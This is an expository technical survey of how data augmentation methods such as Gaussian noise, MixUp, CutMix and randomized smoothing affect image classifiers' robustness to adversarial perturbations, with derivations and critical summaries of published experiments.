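Augmentation moves an input some step away from the original, and training on the result with the same label discourages the model from changing its output along that step. Different kinds of augmentation move inputs in different directions, so whether one helps against an attack depends on which directions it makes the model less sensitive to and which the attacker can still use.

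### Gaussian noise

Suppose a model has one output, f(x), and training minimises the squared error (f(x) − y)², where y is 1 for "cat" and 0 for anything else. Let the noise added to each input value be independent, with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the noise is small, one can expand f to second order around x and average the squared error over the noise. The result is

(f(x) − y)² + σ²‖∇f(x)‖² + σ²(f(x) − y)∇²f(x),

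where ∇f is the input gradient and ∇²f, the Laplacian, is the sum of the second derivatives. The first-order terms cancel because the noise is equally likely to push either way. The last term vanishes if f(x) already equals the average label at x. That leaves the ordinary loss plus σ²‖∇f‖², a penalty on slope that people usually credit to Bishop's work of 1995. It has the same form as the Jacobian penalty that Hoffman and colleagues added by hand.

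The derivation assumes a squared loss, a function with second derivatives, fresh noise at every step, and noise small enough for the expansion to hold. The result is exact for a linear model at any noise level, but doubtful for a deep network at the levels people use. Noise with σ = 0.1 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 5.5, eleven times the usual L2 budget.

The penalty is weak against an attacker because it averages over all directions, and the attacker needs only one. Suppose the gradient at an image has length 2. An attacker with an L2 budget of 0.5 can change the output by about 1, enough to change the predicted class. Noise of the same typical length has σ = 0.5/√3,072, or 0.009, which gives a penalty of 0.0003. A penalty this small does almost nothing to reduce a slope that is steep enough for the attack. In general, if the average squared slope over all directions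 is a, the squared slope in the worst direction can be 3,072 times a. The penalty also applies only at the training inputs and is averaged over them, so it doesn't limit the slope at a particular image or a short distance away.

More noise strengthens the penalty. In this example, the penalty would be 0.04 with σ = 0.1, if the expansion still held. Noise has to be much larger than the attacker's budget to have much effect in either training or testing.

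### Shifts, rotations and colour changes

Classical augmentation moves an image in far fewer directions. Take four adjustments: a horizontal shift, a vertical shift, a rotation and a change of brightness. A small amount αᵢ of each moves the image to approximately

x + α₁t₁ + α₂t₂ + α₃t₃ + α₄t₄,

where the tangent tᵢ is the rate at which the pixels change as one turns up the i-th adjustment. If the amounts are independent, with mean zero and standard deviations sᵢ, the same expansion gives the penalty

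s₁²(t₁·∇f)² + s₂²(t₂·∇f)² + s₃²(t₃·∇f)² + s₄²(t₄·∇f)².

This involves only the slopes along the four tangents, so at least 3,068 of a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 dimensions are unconstrained to first order. If the gradient has no relation to the tangents, the tangents account for about 0.13 per cent of its squared length, and flattening the function completely along all four would shorten the gradient by less than 0.1 per cent.

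Augmentation may achieve little, as the linear model with weights of +0.01 and −0.01 shows. Suppose half the weights are positive and half negative. A change in brightness adds the same amount to every colour value, so its effects on the score gap cancel exactly and the penalty is zero. An attacker who chooses the direction of each change by the sign of its weight still lowers the score gap by 0.96.

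This argument has limits. The tangents differ from one image to the next, because shifting a picture of a frog changes different pixels than shifting a picture of a truck does. A network uses the same parameters for all images, so 50,000 sets of tangents may together constrain it in many more than four directions. Large adjustments also follow curved paths that diverge from the tangents, and a left-to-right flip is not a small step. The calculation therefore doesn't rule out a benefit, but it gives no reason to expect one in the directions an attacker would choose.

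### Data on a thin surface

Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values and are often idealised as lying on a thin surface within it. Ordinary training gives a model no information about inputs off that surface.

Suppose a model is trained on two inputs, (1, 0) with label 1 and (−1, 0) with label −1, so the second feature is always zero. The function f = x₁ + 20x₂ fits both labels perfectly, but its decision boundary passes within 0.05 of each point. Augmentation that varies only x₁ does not penalize the large weight on x₂, but noise does because it varies both features. At σ = 0.1 the penalty is 0.01 × (1² + 20²), or about 4. Setting the weight on x₂ to zero reduces the penalty to 0.01 without worsening the fit, and moves the boundary to a distance of 1 from each point. Even a weak noise penalty can therefore be effective when a steep direction contributes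 nothing to fitting the data. When the direction does contribute, making the function less steep worsens the fit, and a weak penalty may not be enough to outweigh that.

Chowdhury and Urner (2021), in *On the (Un-)Avoidability of Adversarial Examples*, trained small networks on points from curves in a plane and found boundaries running close beside the curves, because nothing in the data favours a more distant boundary. Surrounding each point with extra examples does favour one, but a single radius may suit some regions and not others. In one of their examples, two points with different labels are 0.2 apart on the left of the plane, and another such pair is 1.1 apart on the right. A radius above 0.1 would make the regions around the left-hand points overlap. But with a radius of 0.1, a straight boundary can separate the regions while passing only 0.1 from one of the right-hand points, even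 though a boundary that bent upwards could stay 0.55 from both.

Their adaptive augmentation measures the distance from each training point to the nearest point with a different label, then draws new points from a ball around it whose radius is a fraction c of that distance. If c is at most 0.5, balls around points with different labels can't overlap. They prove that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training point still converges to the correct labels when it trains on this data with c = 0.5, provided that the label is a fixed function of the input. The theorem concerns ordinary accuracy and doesn't cover neural networks, and the sample size it requires grows exponentially with the number of input variables.

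In their experiments, Chowdhury and Urner used c = 2/3, which the theorem does not cover, and added four points per example. They counted a test point as a failure if the network mislabelled it or gave a different label to any of ten random points nearby. The failure rate fell on all five artificial shapes, in one case from 35 to 4 per cent. It also fell on four of six small tabular datasets but rose slightly on the other two, which concern heart disease and Parkinson's disease. Ordinary error did not rise on any of the six.

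Results in two dimensions are a poor guide to images, because a random step in a plane often points roughly toward the boundary, while one in an image's thousands of dimensions rarely does. Suppose the nearest image of another class is 8 away from a CIFAR-10 image, so that c = 0.5 gives a ball of radius 4. If a flat boundary passes 0.2 from the image, well within the usual perturbation budget, only about 0.3 per cent of random points in the ball lie beyond it, and four added points would all fall short of it about 99 per cent of the time.

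### MixUp

MixUp trains on blends of two training examples. Each blended input is λxᵢ + (1 − λ)xⱼ, where λ is a random weight between 0 and 1, and the labels are blended in the same proportions. *How Does Mixup Help With Robustness and Generalization?* (Zhang, Deng and colleagues, 2020) relates this blending to the model's slope. For the losses it considers, training on a blended label is on average the same as picking one of the two labels at random, with probabilities λ and 1 − λ. One can therefore treat each blend as an original example that keeps its own label but moves part of the way towards another training input, a third of the way on average if λ is uniform.

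A second-order expansion of the MixUp loss gives the ordinary loss plus three terms. One penalises the model's squared slope along the differences between training inputs. The other two involve the slope and curvature along those differences, each multiplied by the model's remaining error. In the two-feature example, the training points differ only along x₁, so MixUp never varies x₂ either. If the data lie on a curved surface, blends of training inputs fall off it, so MixUp can constrain some directions that lead away from the data.

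Zhang and colleagues go on to prove that the expanded MixUp loss is at least as large as a second-order approximation to an adversarial loss, which is the average loss after the worst L2 perturbation of each training input. Making the first small makes the second small. The proof covers two-class models with the logistic loss that classify every training point correctly, either linear or built from fully connected layers with ReLU units or max-pooling and no bias terms. (A ReLU unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise.)

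The budget in the theorem is not one that the user can choose. For a training input x it is at most

average of (1 − λ) × ‖x‖ × |cos(∇f(x), x)|,

where the cosine measures how closely the gradient lines up with the input itself. In a linear model without a bias term, the product of the last two factors is exactly the distance from x to the decision boundary. For the networks in the theorem it is the first-order estimate of that distance. The average of 1 − λ is always below a half, and is a third if λ is uniform. In the linear case, the theorem therefore covers only attacks too short to change the label of any training point. It limits how much such attacks can raise the loss, which does reward a larger margin, but it can't show that the boundary is far away. A model whose boundary runs close to the data simply gets a tiny budget.

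The budget that holds for all inputs depends on the smallest cosine. In a toy test of a network with two hidden layers on 100 random points in ten dimensions, the smallest cosine rose from 0.00002 to 0.061 during training, although several points had cosines above 0.8. With uniform λ, a smallest cosine of 0.061 gives a budget of about 2 per cent of the length of the shortest input.

Both sides of the inequality are approximations suited to small steps, but blending can move an input all the way to another image. Zhang and colleagues checked the expansion on a simple two-dimensional dataset and found it close to the true MixUp loss for a logistic regression and a small network. They interpret the theorem as explaining resistance to small, single-step attacks, and leave open whether MixUp can help against PGD and other multi-step attacks, perhaps in combination with adversarial training. The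 theorem does not cover problems with more than two classes or images outside the training set.

### Voting under noise

Noise augmentation can lead to a proof of robustness if one changes how the model makes its predictions. In randomized smoothing, a base model classifies many noisy copies of an input, and the class with the most votes is the prediction. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved that if the base model returns the winning class with probability at least p, where p is above a half, no perturbation with an L2 length below

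σΦ⁻¹(p)

can change the outcome of the vote. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and the certified radius is 1.16. On CIFAR-10 this is more than twice the usual L2 budget, and it also covers every L∞ attack of up to 5/255, though not the customary 8/255.

The proof considers the worst-case base model. When an attacker shifts the input, the cloud of noisy copies shifts with it. Among all base models that give the winning class a share p of the original cloud, the one that loses the most votes has a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. For that model, a shift of length r lowers the winning class's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. In the example, a shift of 0.5 lowers the share from 99 to 91 per cent, and a shift of 1.16 lowers it to 50 per cent. Any other base model with the same p keeps at least as large a share,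 so the theorem needs no assumption about the network. No larger radius can be guaranteed from p alone.

The radius also follows from the margin bound. Let p(x) be the share of votes for a class at x. The function Φ⁻¹(p(x)) never changes by more than 1/σ per unit of distance, and the class keeps its majority while this function is positive. Dividing the margin, Φ⁻¹(p), by the slope limit, 1/σ, gives the radius, σΦ⁻¹(p). Voting thus provides a known limit on the slope, which is hard to calculate for a deep network.

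The theorem holds however one trains the base model, but the radius is useful only if p is high. Noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image a distance of about 28, far from anything in the clean training set, so a network trained only on clean images may not recognise the result. Cohen and colleagues therefore train the base model with Gaussian noise of the same σ. This raises p, which increases the radius that the vote guarantees.

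This guarantee covers only the vote, not the base model. Suppose the base model mislabels only a tiny region 0.01 away from the image. Noisy copies practically never land there, so the vote is unaffected, but an attacker targeting the base model alone needs a step of just 0.01. Ford and colleagues used the same formula to estimate the distance to a flat boundary from errors on noisy images. For the base model, it remains an estimate that depends on the boundary's shape. A two-class linear model, however, always agrees with its own vote, and the certified radius is its exact distance to the boundary.

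In practice nobody can calculate p exactly. Cohen and colleagues used 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class and another 100,000 to find a lower limit on p, with at most a 0.1 per cent chance of certifying too large a radius. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ. Certifying one ImageNet picture took 110 seconds. Their best models for three radii had the following accuracy on ImageNet.

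| L2 radius | Noise level σ | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

More noise makes larger certified radii possible but destroys more of the image, so accuracy falls. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Partition-based Randomized Smoothing* (2024) still treats randomized smoothing as a standard framework for certified robustness.

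### Flat minima

*A Flat Minima Perspective on Understanding Augmentations and Model Robustness* (Yoo and Yoon, 2025) presents a more recent theory, intended to cover most kinds of augmentation. It connects augmentation to the shape of the loss as a function of the model's parameters. A minimum is flat if the loss stays low when every parameter changes a little.

A small change to the parameters can have the same effect on the output as a small change to the input. They argue that a model with zero loss everywhere in a ball around each training image must therefore also have zero loss for a range of nearby parameters, so the loss is flat there. The width of that range depends on how strongly the output responds to each kind of change. With the values they measured on CIFAR-100, a ball of radius 1 around the images guarantees flatness only within a radius of about 0.004 in the parameters.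 They then use flatness and an existing theorem to derive a limit on the error when the distribution of inputs changes.

The argument treats the network as linear for small changes and assumes that training reaches zero loss on the augmented data. It also assumes that the augmentation can produce every point in a ball around each image. Gaussian noise meets this condition, but a family of transformations with four adjustable amounts doesn't, because its outputs form a four-dimensional surface with no volume in 3,072 dimensions. If a model had zero loss throughout the ball, no attack within the ball could succeed, so the flatness of the loss around its parameters would add nothing to the explanation.

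The final limit on error also guarantees little against an attacker. It includes a term for the difference between the training and test distributions, which reaches its maximum when the two never produce the same input. If clean images lie on a thin surface, an attacker can reach that maximum by moving each image slightly off the surface, and the limit then allows an error of 100 per cent.

Yoo and Yoon tested the theory by measuring how often five augmentation methods produce images close to the original. AugMix blends altered copies of an image, RandAugment applies randomly chosen standard operations, and PixMix mixes in other pictures. DeepAugment and StyleAug use neural networks to change an image's appearance. For the attacks, they used PGD with an L2 budget of 0.5 on the CIFAR datasets and 0.25 on tinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet.

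| Augmentation | CIFAR-100 samples within 0.5 of the original | Error under attack, CIFAR-10 | Error under attack, CIFAR-100 | Error under attack, tinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 77.7% | 98.7% | 57.9% |
| AugMix | 9.9% | 70.7% | 92.8% | 61.1% |
| RandAugment | 3.8% | 76.3% | 95.9% | 58.9% |
| PixMix | 0.1% | 65.2% | 90.1% | 63.6% |
| DeepAugment | 0.01% | 91.1% | 98.4% | 52.9% |
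| StyleAug | 0% | 91.1% | 99.7% | 83.5% |

On the CIFAR datasets, the three methods that produce some nearby images led to flatter minima on all three measures and to lower error under attack. Yoo and Yoon take this as strong support for their theory. But PixMix helped most, even though it produces far fewer nearby images than AugMix, and all three methods increased the error on tinyImageNet. Under L∞ attacks of 8/255, every model on all three datasets misclassified more than 98 per cent of images.

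Some of the CIFAR-10 gain under attack came from better accuracy on clean images. AugMix lowered the error under attack by 7.0 percentage points, but it also lowered the error on clean images by 5.4 points. The share of images that the model classified correctly before the attack but incorrectly after it therefore fell by only about 1.6 points, and with RandAugment this share rose by about 4 points. The theory's predictions were more accurate for blur, fog and other common corruptions, where AugMix halved the CIFAR-10 error from 30.5 to 15.2 per cent.

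The nearness test also measures only distance. An augmentation that changed only brightness could pass it by producing many images within 0.5 of the original, even though those images would all lie on a single line and none would vary in the other 3,071 dimensions. The theory excludes MixUp because MixUp changes the labels. The experiments did not include the Carlini–Wagner attack.

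## Experiments with augmentation in ordinary training

Theory has not settled how most augmentations affect adversarial vulnerability, so researchers have to train networks that differ only in their augmentation and then attack them. Hamid Eghbal-zadeh's group did this in the 2020 preprint that introduced the roughness measure and again in a larger study in 2024. Neither study used adversarial training.

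### Classical augmentation, MixUp and GANs

*On Data Augmentation and Adversarial Risk* trained ResNet-50 networks, a standard 50-layer design, on CIFAR-10. Each network used one kind of augmentation, which altered each training image with a set probability. This probability ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with three networks per setting.

Classical augmentation consisted of left-to-right flips, small crops, rotations of up to 2 degrees, and changes of up to 25 per cent in brightness, contrast and saturation. For MixUp, the researchers drew the blending weight uniformly between 0 and 1. For the third kind, they trained two different GANs and generated ten million labelled images with each, 200 for every training image.

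They attacked the networks using PGD with 10 or 100 steps, L2 budgets of 0.25 and 0.5, and L∞ budgets of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1. They measured roughness at L2 distances from 0.25 to 2 for augmentation probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9.

| Augmentation | Error on clean images | Risk under attack | Roughness around test images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | Lowest, 5.39% at best | Among the lowest | Lower than with MixUp |
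| MixUp | Somewhat reduced | Highest | Highest |
| GAN images | Almost unchanged | Lowest | Lower than with MixUp |

MixUp improved accuracy but made the networks easier to attack, so more accurate networks are not always more robust. Networks trained with the three kinds of augmentation had nearly the same roughness at an augmentation probability of 0.1, but the MixUp networks became the roughest as the probability rose. Roughness was also much lower around the original training images than around test images, so measuring it on training data would make a network look too smooth.

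The evidence for classical augmentation is less clear than the table suggests. Under L2 attacks, using more of it did not raise the risk with 10 steps but did with 100, although the risk stayed well below MixUp's. Under L∞ attacks, more classical augmentation lowered the risk. Because the L2 result changed with the longer attack, the 10-step results are unreliable. The preprint is also inconsistent about the attack's step size. The text gives it as a fifth of the budget, but the list of settings gives a step of 0.5 for the budget of 0.25. This is probably a misprint for 0.05, because a step twice as long as the budget would overshoot the permitted region every time.

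The GAN result deserves even less weight. *Adversarial Robustness in Data Augmentation*, an April 2020 workshop paper by the same group, reported that GAN images and MixUp each caused significant vulnerability when used alone, and that classical augmentation produced smoother boundaries than either. The preprint confirms this for MixUp but ranks the GAN-trained networks as the most robust.

The researchers also estimated how much each training image influenced the predictions, by calculating how the loss on a test image would change if that training image were given more weight in training. Augmented images had a wider spread of influence, both helpful and harmful, than the originals. With MixUp, the blended images more often raised the loss on attacked test images than on clean ones. This fits the other results, but the calculation covered only 200 test images and their attacked versions.

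### Five newer methods

Several earlier papers had reported that MixUp and related methods make networks harder to attack. But the researchers had also trained those networks with classical augmentation, and most had tested only one augmentation probability. Eghbal-zadeh, Zellinger and colleagues therefore tested five newer methods alone and then together with classical augmentation in *Rethinking Data Augmentation for Adversarial Robustness* (2024).

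MixUp was one of the five augmentation methods. Manifold MixUp blends the network's internal signals for two images instead of their pixels. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes their labels in proportion to the area each image covers. CutOut blanks out a 16 by 16 pixel square, a quarter of a CIFAR image. The last method replaces a training image with a picture of the same class from a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise.

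The researchers used ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. They tested each method at ten probabilities, from 0.1 to 1. In the combined runs, they also applied classical augmentation with a probability of 0.5. Including classical augmentation alone and a baseline without augmentation, they tested 111 settings on CIFAR-10, with three networks each. CIFAR-100 had only 91 because no diffusion images were available for it.

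The table summarises their results relative to the baseline. Robustness here means lower risk under a PGD attack with 100 steps.

| Method | Accuracy, alone | Robustness, alone | Accuracy, with classical | Robustness, with classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixUp | Slightly lower | Much lower | Much higher | Slightly higher |
| Manifold MixUp | Much higher | Much lower | Much higher | Slightly higher |
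| CutMix | Much higher | Much lower | Much higher | Slightly higher |
| CutOut | Slightly higher | Slightly lower | Much higher | Much higher |
| Diffusion images | Much lower | About the same | Slightly higher | Slightly higher |
| Classical only | – | – | Much higher | Much higher |

The clearest cases are Manifold MixUp and CutMix, which made networks considerably more accurate but also considerably easier to attack. A developer who looked only at test accuracy would have chosen them. With these two methods and with MixUp, networks became easier to attack as the share of altered images grew, which is good evidence that the augmentation was the cause.

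Classical augmentation alone improved robustness greatly, and of the newer methods added to it, only CutOut preserved the full improvement. Adding MixUp, Manifold MixUp, CutMix or diffusion images made the improvement smaller, so these methods seem to take away some of the benefit of the flips and crops. These results are less favourable to the newer methods than Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues' conclusion that they improve robustness only in combination with classical augmentation.

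Accuracy probably falls with diffusion images because each generated picture replaces a real one. At a probability of 1, the network trains on no real photographs.

### How small the gains are

The main results use an L2 budget of 0.1, a fifth of the customary budget for CIFAR-10, and an L∞ budget of 1/255, an eighth of the customary one. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues chose budgets just large enough to show differences between the methods. The table gives the approximate range of risk under attack in their plots, across all methods and probabilities.

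| Attack budget | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| L2, 0.01 | 6–22% | 25–50% |
| L2, 0.1 | 50–90% | 70–95% |
| L2, 0.5 | Over 98% | Over 99% |
| L∞, 1/255 | 60–95% | 84–100% |
| L∞, 8/255 | Over 99% | Over 99% |

Classical augmentation moved the decision boundary far enough to protect some images against very small perturbations, but at the perturbation budgets that researchers usually test, almost every network still fails on almost every image.

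Better accuracy explains only part of the difference at small budgets. Clean error on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 4 to 18 per cent, while the risk at an L2 budget of 0.1 varied much more widely.

Neither of the group's papers specifies the colour scale it uses for its L2 budgets. The 2024 study's L∞ budgets are multiples of 1/255, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1. But many training programs also standardise images by subtracting the average colour and dividing by the standard deviation, which is about 0.25 for CIFAR-10. If the attack operated on standardised values, an L2 budget of 0.1 would be about 0.025 on the 0-to-1 scale.

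The attack results make such a reduction unlikely. At a stated L2 budget of 0.5, PGD fooled every CIFAR-10 network on more than 98 per cent of images, whereas Yoo and Yoon's attack with the same budget gave an error of 77.7 per cent for an unaugmented network. A hidden reduction should have made PGD less successful. The check is rough because the networks and attack settings differ. The scale doesn't affect the ranking of methods within the study, because all the networks were attacked with the same budgets, but it matters for comparisons with other papers.

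PGD was the only attack in either study, so the true risks may be higher. It may also have been less effective against networks trained on ordinary labels, which can become confident enough to mask their gradients. The mixed labels of MixUp and CutMix tend to prevent this, so PGD could find adversarial examples for networks trained with mixing that it would miss for an ordinary one, making mixing look more harmful than it is. Gradient masking can't be the whole explanation, however, because roughness does not depend on gradients and was also high for MixUp and CutMix. A test with AutoAttack would be more convincing.

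### Roughness and the risk it is meant to estimate

Roughness is the share of random points at distance ε from an image that the model labels differently from the image itself. With 10,000 test images and 1,000 points for each, a roughness of 0.5 per cent means that the label changed at 50,000 of the ten million points.

The 2024 paper repeats the preprint's claim that this number approximates the label-change risk, but its results contradict it. In the main comparison, roughness on CIFAR-10 ranged from about 0.3 to 1 per cent, while the risk under L2 attack was at least 50 per cent. On CIFAR-100, roughness ranged from 1 to 4.5 per cent, and the risk was at least 70 per cent.

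The risk under attack includes images that the network misclassified from the start, so it is not directly comparable with the roughness. Subtracting the highest clean error from the lowest risk gives a conservative lower bound on the share of images whose label the attack changed. On CIFAR-10 this is 50 minus 18, or 32 per cent, more than 30 times the highest roughness. On CIFAR-100 it is 70 minus 40, or 30 per cent, nearly seven times the highest roughness. The true label-change risk could be higher, because PGD may have missed some adversarial examples.

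These comparisons assume that roughness and the attack used the same distance, which the paper doesn't make entirely clear. Its appendix lists five distances for roughness, from 0.01 to 2, but includes only four sets of plots. In these four sets, the CIFAR-10 values run from about 0.02 to 0.1 per cent, 0.3 to 1 per cent, 2 to 5.5 per cent, and 4 to 14 per cent. Over short distances, roughness should grow roughly in proportion to distance, and the steps between these ranges fit distances of 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 and 1. If those are the distances, the main comparison uses 0.1, the same as the L2 attack. Even at 1, ten times the attack's distance, roughness is far below the risk.

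If the boundary is nearly flat, a random step of length 0.1 typically moves a CIFAR-10 image only 0.0018 towards it. Roughness at a distance of 0.1 therefore depends almost entirely on images within about 0.005 of a boundary, while PGD can change the label of any image within 0.1. The two measures will rank networks in the same order if augmentation moves the boundary nearer to or further from most images, but they can disagree if it affects only the images that were already very close to the boundary.

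Roughness is more useful for ranking models. Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues report a high correlation between roughness and risk under attack on both datasets, but give no coefficient. Both rose as they increased the share of MixUp images. This is stronger evidence than a comparison between methods, because the rest of the training stayed the same.

The correlation has less support than the large number of plotted points suggests. The 110 augmented settings on CIFAR-10 come from only eleven methods, six of which include classical augmentation. Much of the correlation could therefore reflect only whether a network was trained with classical augmentation.

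The ranking also has exceptions. In the study's summary, CutOut, Manifold MixUp and diffusion images all have medium roughness, but the risk under attack is high for CutOut, medium for Manifold MixUp and low for diffusion images. High clean error may partly explain the mismatch for diffusion images. Images that a network narrowly misclassifies lie close to a boundary, so they add to roughness even if its correct predictions are fairly robust.

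### What the altered images resemble

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues suggest that mixing introduces misleading patterns into the training data. To test this, they used two sets of images that Ilyas and colleagues built in 2019. One set keeps only "robust features", the patterns that an adversarially trained network uses. The other contains "non-robust features", which help an ordinary network predict the label but mean nothing to people.

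They took 10,000 images from each set and 10,000 augmented ones, and used a separate image network to turn every image into a list of 100 numbers. They then checked which set contained each augmented image's nearest neighbour.

| Augmentation | Another augmented image | Robust set | Non-robust set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classical | 77.8% | 8.8% | 13.4% |
| CutOut | 61.8% | 10.0% | 28.2% |
| Diffusion images | 43.4% | 17.7% | 38.8% |
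| MixUp | 27.5% | 19.7% | 52.8% |
| CutMix | 16.2% | 30.1% | 53.7% |

MixUp and CutMix images were closest to the non-robust set, as the researchers expected, but they were also closest to the robust set, because they were less often close to one another. CutMix images had a non-robust neighbour 1.8 times as often as a robust one, not much above the 1.5 for classical augmentation. CutOut had the highest ratio, 2.8, yet reduced robustness only slightly. The test therefore gives little support to the explanation.

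### Slope and curvature

Other researchers have studied augmented networks using different measures of smoothness. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) trained thousands of networks on four image datasets and measured the slope of the class probabilities around test images, using the size of the Jacobian. This measure describes sensitivity to slight random noise, not to an attack. Hoffman and colleagues' penalty also uses the size of the Jacobian, but calculates it from the scores.

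Networks trained on horizontally and vertically shifted copies of the images had smaller slopes and classified new images more accurately. This agrees with Eghbal-zadeh's results for classical augmentation. But Novak and colleagues studied ordinary accuracy, not attacks, and used only fully connected networks, in which every unit receives input from the whole previous layer. These networks have no built-in tolerance of shifts, so shifted training images probably help them more than they help a ResNet, which applies the same filters across the whole image.

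The slope of the probabilities also depends on the network's confidence, as defensive distillation showed. A method that makes a network more confident can reduce this slope without making the network safer, and MixUp, which discourages confidence, may do the opposite. Roughness depends only on labels, so confidence doesn't affect it.

Novak and colleagues found that the slope of the probabilities predicted test accuracy better than the slope of the raw scores did, which is a sensible reason to prefer it for their purpose. But the slope of the probabilities also depends on the model's confidence, which can be misleading when judging vulnerability to attacks.

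They also counted how often a network switched from one linear piece of its function to another as they shifted an image sideways. A ReLU network's function is made of such pieces, so frequent switching is a sign of bending. By both measures, the networks were much more stable near the training data than away from it. They sampled some of the less stable regions along curves that joined images of different classes through blends of those images, which are similar to the blends MixUp uses for training.

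*Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity* (2020) extends this research to more modern networks. It reports that dropout lowers both the test loss and the output's sensitivity to random perturbations. But in Hoffman and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test, dropout made the scores steeper, so the direction of an effect can depend on the measure and the network.

In *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) measured bending directly. At each image they calculated how quickly the slope of the loss changes in the direction where it changes fastest, which is the largest eigenvalue of the matrix of second derivatives. They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with increasing amounts of MixUp, CutMix or CutOut, or with label smoothing, which replaces a label such as "100 per cent cat" with "90 per cent cat" and spreads the rest over the other classes.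 They also took ResNet-50 networks already trained on ImageNet and fine-tuned them on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet.

Label smoothing consistently reduced the curvature on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, MixUp, CutMix and CutOut mostly increased it, but the increase did not consistently grow with the amount of augmentation. On ImageNette, these three showed no consistent pattern, and curvature varied considerably between networks with the same augmentation. Zhang and colleagues studied how to craft attacks that carry over from one network to another, so they don't report how easy the augmented networks themselves were to fool.

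### Why studies of mixing disagree

The CIFAR-10 results for MixUp and CutMix are consistent across two quite different measures, the share of changed labels and the curvature of the loss. The ImageNette results don't confirm them, perhaps because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet. Augmentation may change a network's decision function less when that function is already good.

In the 2024 study, networks trained with MixUp did worse under PGD than networks trained with classical augmentation alone, even when the MixUp networks also used classical augmentation. Earlier reports that MixUp improves robustness may reflect their experimental setup. According to the 2020 preprint, the original MixUp experiments combined it with classical augmentation and tested the fast gradient sign method, a weaker attack than PGD. MixUp theory also predicts a benefit mainly against small, single-step attacks.

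The label smoothing results show that less certain labels do not increase curvature by themselves. MixUp's divided labels may still contribute to the harm, because they train the network to be less certain as soon as an input moves away from an original image. This could reduce the network's margin near the image, where an attacker would start. In Yoo and Yoon's experiments, PixMix, which leaves the label undivided, helped on the CIFAR datasets but not on tinyImageNet. The harm may come from combining blended images with blended labels. To test this, researchers would have to vary images and labels separately in otherwise identical networks and attack the networks with AutoAttack.

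These results also don't apply directly to adversarial training. *Data Augmentation Can Improve Robustness* reports a clear benefit from augmentation there when it is combined with averaging the network's parameters during training.

### Noise at different frequencies

Gaussian noise is the one common augmentation that varies every input value independently. In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) examined which perturbations it protects against. Any image is a sum of wave patterns, in which low frequencies are broad changes, such as a gradual shift from light to dark across the picture, and high frequencies are fine texture.

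The researchers trained one CIFAR-10 network with only flips and crops, and another with flips, crops and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.1. They then added wave patterns, each with an L2 norm of 4, one at a time to 1,000 test images and recorded the error. The network trained without noise was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Noise augmentation made the network much less sensitive to high frequencies but more sensitive to the lowest ones. On images with random noise confined to the lowest frequencies, the network trained without noise made fewer than half as many errors as the one trained with it. The ImageNet experiments showed the same trade-off.

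This pattern also explains many results on CIFAR-10-C, a set of test images with everyday corruptions such as fog and blur. The table gives accuracy averaged over five levels of severity. AutoAugment applies a mixture of standard image operations, which an automatic search selected for accuracy on clean images. The researchers removed its brightness and contrast operations because the test images include those corruptions.

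| Corruption | Flips and crops | With Gaussian noise | With AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shot noise | 68% | 92% | 78% |
| Impulse noise | 54% | 83% | 86% |
| Glass blur | 57% | 80% | 76% |
| Fog | 90% | 72% | 95% |
| Contrast | 82% | 57% | 95% |
| Average of 15 corruptions | 77% | 83% | 86% |

Training with noise raised average accuracy by 6 percentage points but lowered it by 18 points on fog and 25 on contrast changes. Both corruptions consist mostly of low frequencies. AutoAugment improved accuracy on every corruption except pixelation, where accuracy fell from 73 to 71 per cent.

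Frequency is only a partial explanation, however. Yin and colleagues also trained a network on random noise with the same mix of frequencies as fog. This made it less sensitive to low-frequency waves but reduced its accuracy in the most severe fog from 74 to 46 per cent. They suspect that low frequencies are hard for a network to ignore because they carry so much useful information in natural images.

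Roughness would be a poor way to detect this kind of weakness. A random point on a sphere contains all frequencies in about equal amounts, and the nine lowest make up less than 1 per cent of the 1,024 frequencies in a CIFAR image. A network could become much more sensitive to those nine and still get a better roughness score.

The perturbations in these experiments are also far larger than an attacker is usually allowed, and most are random or fixed in advance. PGD perturbations for an ordinary network contain more high-frequency detail than natural images do, so noise augmentation could reduce some of the sensitivity that PGD exploits. But Yin and colleagues warn that an attacker can search for low-frequency perturbations instead, and that an ordinary network is not robust at any frequency except perhaps the very lowest. This is why compressing images to remove fine detail has failed as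 a defence.

More recent work designs augmentation specifically to counter adversarial attacks. *The Power of Many* (2025) computes a general transformation before training and uses it to produce a different adversarial perturbation for each training image. It reports the best results so far among augmentation-based defences. Because the perturbations are adversarial, the method is closely related to adversarial training, though it needs less computation, and its results are not good evidence about the effects of flips, blends or random noise.

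### Tables of data

Eghbal-zadeh and colleagues tested only images and caution that their results may not carry over to other kinds of data. The broadest evidence on tabular data comes from *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024). They trained five kinds of neural network on five datasets, with and without augmentation, and used an attack that combined a gradient method with a genetic search. The attack had to preserve the relationships between features, such as a total equal to the sum of its parts, because a real system might reject an inconsistent entry.

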